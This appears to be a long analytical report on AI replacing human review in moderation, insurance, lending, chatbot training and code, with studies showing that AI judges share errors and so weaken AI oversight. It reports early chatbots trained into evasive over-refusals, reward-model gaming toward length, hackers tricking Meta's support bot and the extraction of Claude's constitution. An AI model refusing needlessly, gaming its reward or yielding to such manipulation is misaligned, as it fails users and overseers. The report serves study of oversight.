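Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews some of the company's moderation decisions, can take cases from anywhere in the world. Its co-chairs gave the March announcement a qualified welcome. Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, expect that the models could reduce wrongful removals, improve moderation in neglected languages and spare reviewers from some horrible material. Some of these jobs consisted of watching violence all day, which is easy to forget when discussing displacement.

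They also warn that AI still struggles with sarcasm, humour and coded language. They want Meta to publish its test results and show how the models perform across cultures and in conflict zones. This would supply much of the missing data. Infobae reports that in June 2026 the Board recommended clearer explanations for disabled accounts and better appeals, with human review of difficult cases.

Meta's Oversight Board can usefully question the company in public, but it can't force Meta to redesign its systems. Meta has committed to "implementing or exploring the feasibility of implementing" 80% of the 326 recommendations it had answered by the end of 2025, though a promise to explore feasibility is fairly undemanding.

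### Can appeals make up for automated first review?

Suppose a model removes a million posts and 9% of the removals are wrong, roughly Meta's current figure for Facebook. If users appeal 10% of those 90,000 wrongful removals and human reviewers restore 80% of the appealed posts, the appeals fix 7,200 mistakes and leave 82,800.

If 5% of the people whose posts deserved removal also appeal, reviewers would face about 54,500 appeals in total. At two minutes each, these would take around 1,800 hours, or a year's work for one person. Difficult cases would take longer, but Meta could afford that too, so staffing isn't necessarily the obstacle. The appeals process is limited more by the 81,000 wronged users who never appealed. Cutting the model's error rate from 9% to 8% would prevent 10,000 wrongful removals, more than the entire appeals process corrects.

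Some mistakes also never reach an appeal. The Decoder's insider says the models cause harmless posts to be shown to fewer people, and a user may not notice when this happens to her post. If Meta wrongly leaves up a threat, the person targeted has to find and report it before Meta does anything about it.

Appeals don't always get an answer either. Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, recorded 514 incidents on Meta's platforms in the first half of 2026, against 210 in all of 2025. Infobae cautions that the count includes only cases the group could document, and doesn't establish that AI caused them or that each was a mistake. The rise could partly reflect more people knowing about the group. Of the 296 cases across all platforms with a reported appeal, only 98 had a documented reply, and nobody knows whether a person wrote those replies.

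Automating user support creates a security risk, because a bot that can restore an account to its owner can also give it to a hacker. Hutchinson reports that hackers tricked Meta's AI support bot into giving them access to about 20,000 Instagram accounts.

Appeals are therefore a poor substitute for an accurate first decision. They are more useful for showing where the model makes mistakes, if Meta tracks which languages and rules produce the most reversals and retrains the model. Meta would still need random checks to find mistakes affecting people who don't appeal.

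### When a company automates its review of itself

Meta also assesses the risks of its products before it launches or changes them. In May 2025 the US public radio network NPR, citing internal documents, reported that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these assessments. Previously, people had to approve updates. According to Fortune (2025), the areas due for automation included AI safety, risks to young people, violent content and the spread of falsehoods.

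In an NPR story carried on the local station WYSU's site (2025), a former Meta executive warned that launching products faster, with "less rigorous scrutiny and opposition", would create higher risks. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, accepted that the process could be more efficient, but told NPR that the quality of review would suffer if Meta pushed automation too far.

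According to WBHM's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, Meta had said the same week that language models were starting to outperform people in some areas of content policy. This is weak evidence that they can assess product risks, because those assessments are harder to check. Anyone with the rules and enough context can judge within minutes whether a post was rightly removed. A product review predicts how a new feature will affect millions of people, and the actual effects may take years to emerge or never become clear, so there is no obvious way to calculate whether an AI makes fewer mistakes than human reviewers.

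Nobody can appeal an AI's approval of a new feature, either. A teenager harmed by a recommendation feature won't know that an AI approved it, whereas a man who loses his account knows that Meta made a decision about him.

The reviewer's independence also matters much more here. Part of a risk assessor's job is to obstruct colleagues who want to launch something. A company that controls the model doing this job can adjust the model or reword the submission until the product passes. A human assessor can refuse to sign, complain to a director or testify later. The 2014 legal advice on Robodebt, for example, didn't stop the scheme but later helped establish what officials had known.

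Human assessors are not a reliable safeguard, because Meta pays them and they may learn not to object. An AI could examine every small update that busy people would approve with little scrutiny, and log the reasons for each decision. But someone outside the product team has to read the log. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, has had Meta under an agreement since 2012 and might be well placed to do so. It could ask how often the AI flagged a problem with a launch and what the product team did next.

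## Training data: AI feedback in place of human judgments

A user whose post Meta removes can appeal the removal, but not the thousands of earlier decisions from which the model learned what to remove. She will probably never find out what those decisions were. People used to make nearly all such decisions, but an AI now makes many of them when companies train language models.

### People in the data

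Before training a model, someone has to decide which data to collect, label them, clean them and check their quality. Zha, Bhat and colleagues (2023) argue in *Data-centric Artificial Intelligence* that these tasks need people when the aim is to match the data to human expectations. Software can fill in missing values without any information about what people want, but a label often expresses someone's opinion. For language models, people also rank the model's answers.

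In the earlier loan example, analysts marked the bank's old loans as good or bad. Suppose that out of 1,000 borrowers, 60 stopped paying altogether and another 90 missed a payment but caught up. The analysts can call 6% of the loans bad, or 15% if they include the second group. If that group contains many seasonal workers, the model will learn from the wider definition to give seasonal workers lower scores. A fruit picker who applies five years later may be refused because of that definition, and neither he nor the loan officer will see this in his file. Under the ICO's draft guidance, the analysts' work doesn't count as human involvement in his refusal, so the bank could replace them with AI without changing the decision's legal status.

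Data scientists have long expected to lose some of this work. For *Human-AI Collaboration in Data Science* (2019), Wang, Weisz and colleagues interviewed 20 data scientists at IBM. Nearly all thought automation was the future of their field, though they also thought it would always need their input. The tools they discussed mostly cleaned data and built models, and people could still supply the labels.

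### Training on human preferences

A language model first learns to predict text, which doesn't teach it which of two plausible answers people would prefer. Developers teach it these preferences with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). According to *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the method has two main parts: turning people's choices into a scoring function, and adjusting the language model to score higher.

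Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether she can stop taking her blood pressure tablets, since she feels fine.

1. The chatbot writes two answers. Answer A tells her to ask a doctor and adds nothing. Answer B explains that high blood pressure often has no symptoms and suggests calling her doctor before she changes anything.
2. A paid worker reads both and picks one.
3. Developers collect thousands of such choices and train a second model, the preference model, to predict them. It gives each answer a score.
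4. The chatbot writes new answers, the preference model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Developers usually assume that the scores, *r*, determine the chance that a worker prefers B to A as follows (the Bradley-Terry model):

P(B preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_B − *r*_A))

If the scores are equal, the chance that a worker picks B is 50%. It rises to 73% if B scores one point higher and to 95% if B scores three points higher. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the workers' choices as well as possible.

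People judge answers only in step 2. In step 4 the preference model takes their place, so RLHF already relies on an AI for most of the judging.

The workers' choices also depend on what the developers ask them. For its early models, Anthropic asked workers which answer was less harmful. Answer A is hard to call harmful, and the chatbot learned to say things like "I can't answer that", sometimes for the rest of the conversation.

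### A written principle and a second model

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced the workers in step 2 with a language model, but only for judgments about harm. They first had Anthropic's chatbot criticise and rewrite its own harmful answers according to written principles, then trained it on the rewrites. The new chatbot produced two answers to each prompt, and a second model picked one according to a principle drawn at random from a list of 16. One principle was to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".

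The second model gave a probability, for example 80% for answer B, and this probability became the label. As before, the labels trained a preference model, which guided the chatbot's further training. Developers call this reinforcement learning from AI feedback.

AI took over one large job from people, which was comparing answers for harm, and it supplied 182,831 of these comparisons. People supplied 135,296 comparisons about helpfulness and compared the finished models over 18,000 times. They had also written more than 42,000 of the prompts meant to provoke harmful answers.

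In those final comparisons, workers judged the new models less harmful than models trained on human labels. But the test was not quite fair, because the human labels were produced under old instructions that rewarded evasive answers, while the workers who judged the finished models had been told to prefer thoughtful answers to evasive ones. Bai and colleagues acknowledge this. It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement came from using AI and how much from better instructions. AI does make the instructions much easier to change, since developers can rewrite a principle and generate new labels without hiring anyone.

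In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) at Google compared human and AI feedback more directly. They trained some models on human labels and others on labels from a larger language model, then had people judge the results.

| Task and measure | AI feedback | Human feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Summaries: preferred to those of a model without this training | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful dialogue: preferred to that of a model without this training | 63% | 64% |
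| Dialogue on harmful topics: answers judged harmless | 88% | 76% |

The differences on the first two tasks were not statistically significant, and people who compared the two kinds of model directly were about evenly split. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

This is good evidence that AI labels can replace those of ordinary workers on ordinary tasks, but weaker evidence about hard cases. Most people can judge the summaries, which were of Reddit posts. And when the team tested ways of asking the AI to label summaries, they used only pairs where a human had strongly preferred one.

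### What AI labels cost and what they get wrong

By 2026, AI feedback was a regular part of training for at least one major chatbot. Anthropic says that Claude creates training data, including rankings of possible responses, using the company's constitution, which describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from Claude. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that NVIDIA mixes human and AI feedback, and describes industry practice as opaque. Outsiders therefore can't tell what share of the labels still comes from people.

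According to the textbook, a human preference label costs $1 or more and an AI label costs less than one cent. At those prices, the 182,831 comparisons about harm would cost about $183,000 or more if people labeled them and less than $1,830 if a model did.

AI can now also write part of the standard it applies. The textbook includes prompts for having a model write the marking criteria for a question and give each one a weight. Most examples for training models to use tools such as search engines are also machine-made, because human-written examples are expensive.

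*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review with the same main title as the textbook, agrees that AI feedback can match human feedback on summaries and dialogue. It says the central questions are how well the AI's choices match human judgment and how the AI's bias affects the model that learns from them.

The textbook describes AI preference labels as "low-noise and high-bias". Suppose workers choose the worse answer 25% of the time, at random. An AI judge does so only 10% of the time, but in every case the worse answer is the longer one. Over 100,000 comparisons, the workers' mistakes largely cancel out, and the preference model still learns which answers are better. The AI's mistakes all favour length, so the preference model learns to reward length, and the chatbot learns to write longer answers to everything. The AI judge could therefore produce a worse chatbot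 than the workers would, even though it makes fewer mistakes.

Developers can remove some biases quite easily. Lee and colleagues found that the order of the answers influenced AI judges, especially small ones, so they asked about each pair twice, once in each order, and averaged the results. If a judge gives answer A 70% when it comes first and 40% when it comes second, the label is 55%. Averaging wouldn't correct a preference for long answers, because swapping the order doesn't change their length.

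Further training can make a small bias much worse. As the textbook explains, the preference model's score can keep rising while the answers get worse. Bai and colleagues saw this in 2022, when chatbots they had trained for too long began adding phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers to harmful prompts.

Human labels have biases too. Workers paid to compare answers may not want what users want, and Lee and colleagues suspected that their human evaluators also favoured longer answers.

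### The work left for people

People still write the principles, with some help from AI models. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists "several Claude models" among its authors and thanks outside reviewers. Bai and colleagues had chosen their 16 principles in what they called a fairly ad hoc way, and thought a wider group of stakeholders should develop later versions.

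People are also needed to audit the AI's labels. Suppose an AI labels 100,000 comparisons and experts label a random 1,000 of them. If the AI chose the longer answer 70% of the time and the experts did so 58% of the time, the AI probably favours longer answers about 12 percentage points more often than experts would, give or take three. Developers can then correct for this bias. The statistical review cites 2026 research on a similar method, which combines many biased AI labels with a small number of good human ones.

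At $10 per expert label, an audit like this would cost $10,000. That is far less than labelling everything by hand, but more than ten times the cost of the 100,000 AI labels, which would be under $1,000. A company that switched to AI to save money may be reluctant to spend that much on checking the labels.

A random sample also contains few rare cases. If one comparison in 500 concerns drug doses, the experts will see about two in a sample of 1,000. The company would have to pick out such cases deliberately and pay doctors or pharmacists to label them. Their labels may be most useful here, because an ordinary worker might miss the same error as the AI. Companies disclose so little that it is hard to know how much of this they do.

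### Who answers for the labels?

A company that trains a model on human labels can struggle to explain what it has trained the model to do. Bai and colleagues point out that these labels often stay private, and that publishing them would explain little because nobody can summarise the combined effect of tens of thousands of choices. If a journalist asks why a chatbot won't discuss blood pressure tablets, the company can only point to many separate choices by workers who never set a policy.

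If a company publishes a written constitution, the journalist can quote a sentence from it and question the company about it. This makes it clearer, in Bovens's terms, who the actor is and what it has to justify. Labellers were never very accountable for a chatbot's behaviour, so replacing them with a public document can improve accountability.

But the labels also depend on how the model interprets the document. A wise, ethical, polite and friendly person might explain the risks of stopping the tablets or refuse to discuss them without a doctor, so two models could apply the principle differently. The model's interpretation matters more when the rules are looser. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that the latest version relies less on rigid rules and more on reasoning from principles, but keeps some absolute bans, such as on helping with bioweapons.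 To check how a model applied the principles, a regulator would need its labels as well as the document.

The public may also see the document only after the model is released. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) recounts how Richard Weiss got the newly released Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long description of its values in late 2025. Anthropic confirmed that it had used the text in training and published the full constitution in January 2026. Until Weiss extracted the text, users could not question the document that had shaped the model.

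With AI feedback, a single mistake can also affect more of the training data. In the 2022 experiment, each principle was used for about 11,400 comparisons on average, so one badly worded principle could do more damage than one careless worker, though it would also be easier to find and correct.

Finally, fewer people read what the model writes. Bai and colleagues warn that developers could release models that people haven't thoroughly tested or observed. A worker comparing answers for politeness might notice that the chatbot keeps giving the wrong dose of a medicine. An AI judge given a principle about politeness would probably just pick the politer answer. On the other hand, part of the human work is provoking a chatbot into saying vile things, which few people would regret giving up.

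### Six steps in the Socioscope project

The Socioscope, a research project on food, documents its division of labour between people and AI much more openly. Its researchers interview farms, shops and other organisations trying to make the food system more sustainable. By July 2026 they had collected 686 cases from 31 countries, with about 1,430 hours of recordings. *Large-Scale Qualitative Research with AI* (Lahlou, Caicedo and colleagues, 2026) lists 59 steps in the process and gives a human version of each, an automated version where one exists, and the reason for the researchers' choice.

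| Step | Who does it | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deciding whether to study an organisation | People | This scientific judgment shapes the sample |
| Making first contact | People | The first impression matters, and software is no substitute |
| Conducting the long interview | People | The quality of the data depends on it |
| Transcribing recordings | Software | It costs 96% less, with no detected loss of quality |
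| Anonymising transcripts | Software | It applies the rules consistently |
| Checking content against the protocol | Software | It scores a fixed checklist consistently, and a person gets the uncertain cases |

The researchers keep people involved where the result depends on judgment, rapport or accountability. Choosing the better of two chatbot answers also takes judgment, yet AI developers have automated much of that work. Cost may partly explain the difference, since developers need hundreds of thousands of labels and the Socioscope needed only a few thousand decisions about whom to study.

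A person should make the selection decision because mistakes are hard to repair. If the team rejects an organisation, its views never enter the data. The team approved 45% of the 3,247 candidates in its log and kept a record of the rest, so others can check the selection for bias. AI still has some influence, because it writes the short description that the team uses to judge each candidate. Local contacts supply information that the description may lack.

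First contact costs €28 of a coordinator's time per organisation. Automating it would cost nothing on paper, saving about €19,000 across 686 cases. The researchers decided against automating it because they expect misunderstandings to cost more later. That is plausible, but they don't report testing it.

The interview lasts about an hour and a quarter, and a good interviewer can follow up an unexpected answer. But only five or six of the 30 interviewers tested in a trial phase worked well enough in a team and followed instructions closely enough to stay. The project responded with training and closer checks, and continued to use human interviewers.

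Transcription is probably the easiest step to automate for widely spoken languages, but no software could transcribe an interview in isiXhosa, so someone had to do it by hand. Software also sometimes attributed the interviewer's words to the interviewee. The researchers keep every original recording, so they can correct such errors or repeat the step with better tools.

Anonymising depends on the accuracy of the transcript. If the transcription software spells one farmer's name in three ways, the anonymising program may treat her as three people. It can also apply its rules consistently and still leave a name in the text.

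The project ran about 50 checks on each of the first 300 cases, overseen by dedicated staff, and has gradually moved more of the checking to language models. Sending uncertain cases to a person is sensible, but it catches an error only if the model is uncertain about it. The checks also affect interviewers' pay. When an interviewer sends an invoice, an AI writes a quality report, which the lead researchers or their delegate read before releasing the money. Interviewers can see the assessment of their work.

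Little is known about how well the automated steps perform. Lahlou and colleagues say they can't yet publish error rates, so "no detected loss" could mean nobody has looked hard enough. A separate human review of 197 cases found that they covered 60% of a 39-point checklist on average, but this measured missing material, much of which could have been already absent from the interviews. In 2024, the team designed a direct comparison of people and language models, with 116 questions about eight cases, but the students running it never finished.

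## Are people being displaced? The cases compared

The Socioscope's researchers decided step by step which jobs to give to software, and published their reasons. Few organisations do that, so some of the reasons in this table are inferences from documents, staff accounts and company statements.

| Case | Where the person stood | What changed | Why | Human role that remained or appeared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
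| NaviHealth | Case managers followed patients, and physicians decided on denials | Managers set targets that tied staff to an algorithm's estimate | Shorter stays cost insurers less | Physicians still sign denials, and outsiders hear appeals |
| Cigna | Nobody examined many cheap claims | Software selects claims to refuse, and doctors sign in batches | Refusing the claims became cheaper than paying them | Doctors who sign |
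| Credit scoring in Europe | A loan officer at the lender | Lenders refuse nearly everyone with a low score | Scores are quick and cheap to use | Staff who hear objections |
| Robodebt | An officer gathered evidence before raising a debt | A formula raised debts automatically | The government expected large savings | Recipients had to find the evidence, and tribunals heard appeals |
| Claude Code | The user approved each risky command | An AI classifier approves most of them | Users tired of the prompts and approved nearly everything | The user sets the task and reads the result |
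| Code review | A colleague read most changes | AI tools review most changes, and people review a smaller share | AI-written code outgrew the reviewers | Colleagues who concentrate on design |
| Meta | Contract workers judged flagged posts | Language models do about half of the reviews | Scale and probably cost, though Meta disputes the latter | Staff write rules, test models and decide some appeals |
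| Chatbot training | Paid workers compared answers | Models make many of the comparisons | AI labels cost far less | People write principles and check samples |

The call screeners in Allegheny County aren't in the table because the county added a risk score without taking the decision away from them.

### Where an AI reviewer really replaced someone

In four of the eight cases, AI took over a check that people used to make. Claude Code is the clearest case, because the classifier does exactly what the user did. Chatbot training comes close, since a model now compares answers that another model wrote. At Meta, many posts reach review because a user reported them, so the language model often makes the first decision instead of checking an earlier one. In code review, AI only partly replaced people, who still looked at most changes at the company described earlier.

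Robodebt and automated credit refusals removed people from the decision. Only the credit refusals replaced them with a statistical model, since Robodebt used a formula in place of Australia's welfare officers. NaviHealth and Cigna kept their physicians, but largely in name, if the former employees are right. Some people also moved to another stage of the process, usually alongside one of these other changes. For example, Meta's experts write rules that models apply, and many code reviewers now spend more of their time on design.

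In all four replacement cases, individual decisions are usually minor and nobody has a legal right to an initial decision by a human. The other four cases concern money or medical care for a named person. The law may explain the difference, but so may the technology available at the time. Robodebt ended in 2019, before any language model could have read a welfare file and phoned an employer. Medicare's current pilot is better evidence for the legal explanation, because it uses AI to screen requests for treatment but still requires a clinician for every refusal.

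### Four premises

Anyone who expects AI to take over the remaining checks needs something like the following premises:

1. Automated systems produce more output than people can review.
2. AI review becomes cheaper and more accurate than human review.
3. Organisations adopt whatever is cheaper and more accurate.
4. The law permits this, or accepts a reviewer in name only.

The first premise is true of code, posts and training labels, and it may soon be true of much office work. TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions* cites a 2026 Deloitte report in which 74% of companies planned to deploy AI agents within two years, but only 21% of respondents said they had a mature way to govern them. However, Australia's welfare department and Cigna created much of the volume themselves, and NaviHealth's problem wasn't obviously a shortage of reviewers.

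AI review is cheaper than human review. There is good evidence that it is also more accurate for dangerous shell commands and ordinary comparisons of chatbot answers, but the evidence is disputed for Meta's posts and almost absent for product risk assessments. In most comparisons, the human reviewers also had little time or little at stake. Such a comparison is fair if the organisation would otherwise employ people like that, but it doesn't establish that AI would do better than the Allegheny screeners.

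On the third premise, the cases suggest that organisations care more about cost than accuracy. Robodebt was much less accurate than the officers it replaced, and the government defended it for years. This priority makes displacement more likely, because people can lose a task before a machine can do it well. There are exceptions, such as the Socioscope's decision to keep paying people to make first contact.

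Whether the fourth premise holds depends on the stage. The laws described earlier let AI approve shell commands, compare chatbot answers, make the first decision to remove a post and, in Britain, refuse most loans. They require a person for many medical denials and for contested decisions with significant effects, but even then an organisation can often comply with a fairly passive reviewer. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price point out that the law regularly affects whether organisations keep people in the loop or remove them, and they warn policymakers against simply adding a person to address an algorithm's weaknesses.

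All four premises hold fairly well for coding agents and training labels. They also hold for Meta's first reviews if Meta is right about accuracy. The fourth premise fails for medical denials and formal appeals, where people will probably stay but do less of the work.

### "Just a matter of time"

*Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) is mainly about who should own software that runs itself, but Fagan also argues that human oversight will erode. He imagines a company whose software prepares tax returns and rereads the tax code to keep its advice current. The directors have to decide whether human specialists should double-check the updates. If the software is better than the specialists, he thinks the directors could drop the check, as people do with a spreadsheet's sums, and only make sure the software stays better, perhaps by keeping it up to date. He concludes that "the erosion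 of oversight is just a matter of time" because the economy rewards people for building machines that outperform humans.

Fagan's prediction is more conditional than that phrase suggests. He accepts that people will remain essential for tasks where they are better than machines or at least competitive, and he says monitoring might be one of them. He also says that every corporation today relies on managers' discretion, because nobody can fully foresee how circumstances will change. Where customers are uneasy about automation, he expects companies to split the service, for example by having software prepare a tax return and a person handle any audit. Meta divides first reviews and appeals over disabled accounts in a rather similar way.

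The spreadsheet is a poor comparison for most of the decisions in the table. Anyone can check a sum, and the right answer never changes, but it is much harder to establish whether a bank was right to refuse a loan, because no one can see whether the applicant would have repaid it. Even with the latest version installed, the directors would need people to work through a sample of cases independently to know that the software is still better than the specialists. That would take far fewer people than checking every return, so Fagan may be right about most of the jobs. He would be right about all of them only if an AI could also do this sample work reliably.

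There is also some evidence that companies don't all follow the same path towards autonomy. In March and April 2026, Bosch and colleagues interviewed 18 senior practitioners in fields from banking to defence. Two of the researchers had previously described companies as climbing a five-level ladder of autonomous software engineering. Because of the interviews, the team replaced the ladder with eight separate dimensions, one of which is human oversight, and stopped treating higher levels as inherently better. The sample was small and not meant to be representative, but the findings suggest that a company with heavy human oversight isn't necessarily at an earlier stage of the same path.

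Whereas Fagan makes a forecast, Lobel (2024) argues in *Automation Rights* that the law should sometimes remove people from decisions. She wants a right to demand AI, and a duty to use it, where it outperforms people. In some circumstances she would forbid human intervention altogether. Woods (2022), in *Robophobia*, also discusses banning human involvement as one way to counter prejudice against machines.

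Lobel's main complaint is that critics judge AI by its failures without asking how often people fail at the same task. She would compare the two on six points:

- performance, including accuracy, consistency, safety and speed
- how many people the service can reach
- how well anyone can explain the decisions
- how easily anyone can trace and detect failures
- prospects for improvement
- how liability works

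She gives the example of aircraft that fly only 1,000 feet apart vertically. International rules allow this if the instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is flying. She also supports the California governor's vetoes of bills that would have required a human safety operator in self-driving trucks, partly because a driver who overrides the system could make the truck less safe.

This is a reasonable way to frame the question, and the break-even condition for human review supports it, because once a machine is accurate enough, a reviewer adds more errors than she removes. Lobel's own examples support her principle only weakly. The pilots on those flights give up the controls but stay in the cockpit, trained to take over, so they are on the loop. Her child-welfare example is a study of tools that helped caseworkers, and improving caseworkers' decisions is not a reason to remove them.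 The six comparisons could also favour people. The Allegheny screeners, for example, had information that the score lacked and might well outperform the tool.

### Appeals, rehiring and new jobs

The legal scholar Meg Leta Jones argues that humans "will always be in the loop" because people and machines depend on each other. That is probably true if the loop includes whoever designs the system, but it doesn't mean that anyone will read a particular applicant's file.

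A more specific objection is that people want a human to hear their complaint. Lobel herself cites research in which patients gave up better care to have a human decide. This demand and the legal duties make appeals the hardest stage to automate fully. But the insurance and moderation cases showed that most people who are refused something never appeal, so an appeals team can be much smaller than the team that used to make the first decisions.

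Several companies have also brought staff back. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia cut 45 customer service jobs in July 2025 after introducing an AI voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire as 32% of Bosses Rehire Roles*, the union replied that calls were rising and staff were working overtime. The bank reversed the cuts in August and admitted that it had not properly considered whether it needed the jobs. The payments company Klarna resumed hiring customer service staff in 2025, though its chatbot still handles routine enquiries. Ford is often listed with these companies, but IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* notes that Ford never said all 350 of the veteran engineers it newly hired or promoted had been dismissed because of AI.

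Surveys suggest that such reversals are common. In a Robert Half survey of about 2,000 American hiring managers, 32% reported that their organisation had cut a role mainly because of AI and later refilled it. Of those, 38% said the work had needed more human oversight or quality control than they expected. That is about 12% of all the managers surveyed if the 32% is a share of everyone, but press reports differ on this. One of the two IBTimes UK articles at first describes the 32% as a share of managers who had cut a job.

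Other surveys asked employers who had already made cuts how those cuts turned out. HCAMag's *Businesses rush to rehire staff after regretted AI-driven cuts* describes a February 2026 poll of 600 human resources professionals by Careerminds, which found that about two thirds of organisations with AI-led layoffs had refilled at least a quarter of the roles. Careerminds helps laid-off workers find jobs and Robert Half recruits staff, so both have a commercial interest in the subject. In a survey by Orgvue, 39% of business leaders had made staff redundant because of AI, and 55% of those thought it was a mistake. So nearly 18% of all the leaders surveyed had made such cuts and did not call them a mistake.

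Large cuts seem to be less common than the headlines suggest. TechSpot reports that only 20% of the 321 customer service leaders Gartner surveyed in October 2025 had reduced headcount while adopting AI. In another Gartner study, described by Fortune (2026), companies that got high returns from autonomous operations had cut staff at about the same rate as companies that got poor returns. Gartner (2026) predicts that half of the companies that blamed staff cuts on AI will rehire people for similar work by 2027, under different job titles, which implies that the other half won't.

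S&P Global provides evidence in the other direction. Over the past year, the share of businesses that said AI had reduced their staff was 5 percentage points higher than the share that said AI had increased it. Previously, the two shares had been equal or slightly more businesses had reported increases. For 2026, respondents expected reductions to lead by 2 points.

None of this evidence directly measures the displacement of reviewers. Most of the surveys count jobs of every kind, and call centre workers whom a bank rehires to answer the phone don't oversee automated decisions. Robert Half's 38% is the most relevant figure because it concerns oversight that employers had underestimated. It also suggests that some employers realised they needed a reviewer only after that person had left.

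People can also move into setting rules and auditing. IBM plans to triple its entry-level hiring in the United States. Thubron's *More companies are rehiring workers they replaced with AI* reports that the new jobs will involve human judgment, customers and the oversight of AI systems. IBM's human resources assistant resolves 94% of routine queries, which would leave 6% for people. At the technology services company Cognizant, staff used to approve every transaction of certain kinds that an agent started. TechTarget reports that the company now lets agents do more alone, and that some agents decide when another agent's transaction needs a person.

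These new roles count against the claim that people will vanish from automated decisions, but they don't necessarily go to the reviewers whose work is automated. A contract moderator in the Philippines who loses her queue to a model doesn't automatically become a policy expert at Meta. The shift to expert roles may also be hard to sustain. An analyst quoted by TechTarget points out that call centres now pass people only the difficult exceptions, and junior staff no longer learn the process from the easy cases. Bainbridge had the same worry about plant operators in 1983.

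### Models that make the same mistakes

The technical objection is that an AI reviewer may miss the same errors the first model makes. Models from different companies often learn from similar data in similar ways, so a second model's review may add less than it seems to.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using the published answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. In a second set, with 349 models and usually more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company tended to agree more. So did accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

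A model that marks another model's answers will accept any mistake it would have made itself. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those related to the judge. The judges underestimated stronger models, since a judge marks a right answer wrong when its own answer is different.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI judges favour models that resemble them. Nine judges marked 39 models' answers to 8,707 difficult questions without an answer key. The researchers knew the right answers from a multiple-choice version, and measured similarity as how far each judge and model agreed beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, even after the researchers controlled for the models'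 accuracy. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a larger Llama model as 67% correct, although the small Qwen model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice questions and the Llama model 51%. Among the models studied, more capable ones also made more similar mistakes.

Using a panel of judges helps less than one might hope. If *n* judges' errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, the panel carries about as much independent evidence as this number of judges:

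*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have been unanimously wrong on about 0.02% of such items. Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence, because the answer counted as correct was the one most of 100 people had chosen.

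Newer models still tend to make the same mistakes as one another. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two answers in 400 pairs where the better one was known. The three were 91–93% accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they provided only as much evidence as about 1.4 independent judges. Smaller open models shared few errors with leading ones. Adding them to a panel produced more independent evidence, but the mixed panel's majority vote was right slightly less often on these pairs (91.5%, against 93.3% for the three strong models alone). On 300 harder pairs about safety, where the strong models averaged only 71%, the mixed panel did better.

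The same thing happens with specialised questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions.

### Why a reviewer with 92% accuracy may catch 40% of errors

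Suppose a bank has an AI reviewer check its lending model. Each is right on 92% of applications, about the same as the three strong judges. When the two disagree, a loan officer decides, and she is always right (a generous assumption). If each model is wrong with probability *p*, the chance that both are wrong about the same application is

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

| Out of 1,000 applications | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.56 |
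| --- | --- | --- |
| Errors by the lending model | 80 | 80 |
| Disagreements that go to the officer | 147 | 65 |
| Errors that both models make, which nobody catches | 6 | 48 |

The reviewer would score 92% in a test whether its errors were independent of the lending model's or correlated with them. With independent errors it would catch 74 of the lending model's 80 mistakes, but with correlated errors it would catch only 32, or 40%. The bank might even be pleased with the second result, because the two models would rarely disagree and the officer would have less to do. The officer also matters a great deal, because if the reviewer simply overruled the lending model, its own mistakes would replace the ones it corrected and the error rate would stay at 8% in both columns.

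The correlation of 0.56 comes from judging chatbot answers, and it could be higher or lower for loans. But a test on planted errors can mislead for a similar reason. Anthropic's classifier blocked a slightly larger share of planted dangerous commands than of real ones. The difference may be chance, since there were so few real cases, but it could also arise if the classifier sometimes shared the agent's misunderstanding of what the user wanted.

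Human reviewers aren't necessarily independent either. Kohli estimates that a panel of people is worth four to six independent votes, roughly twice as many as the models. That estimate probably overstates their independence, because it treats the people as interchangeable and measures their errors against the majority view of the same group. The people also hadn't seen a machine's answer before giving their own. A radiologist or loan officer who has seen one tends to move towards it, which makes her errors correlate with the machine's. An AI reviewer that catches 40% of errors could still be much better than a tired person who approves almost everything.

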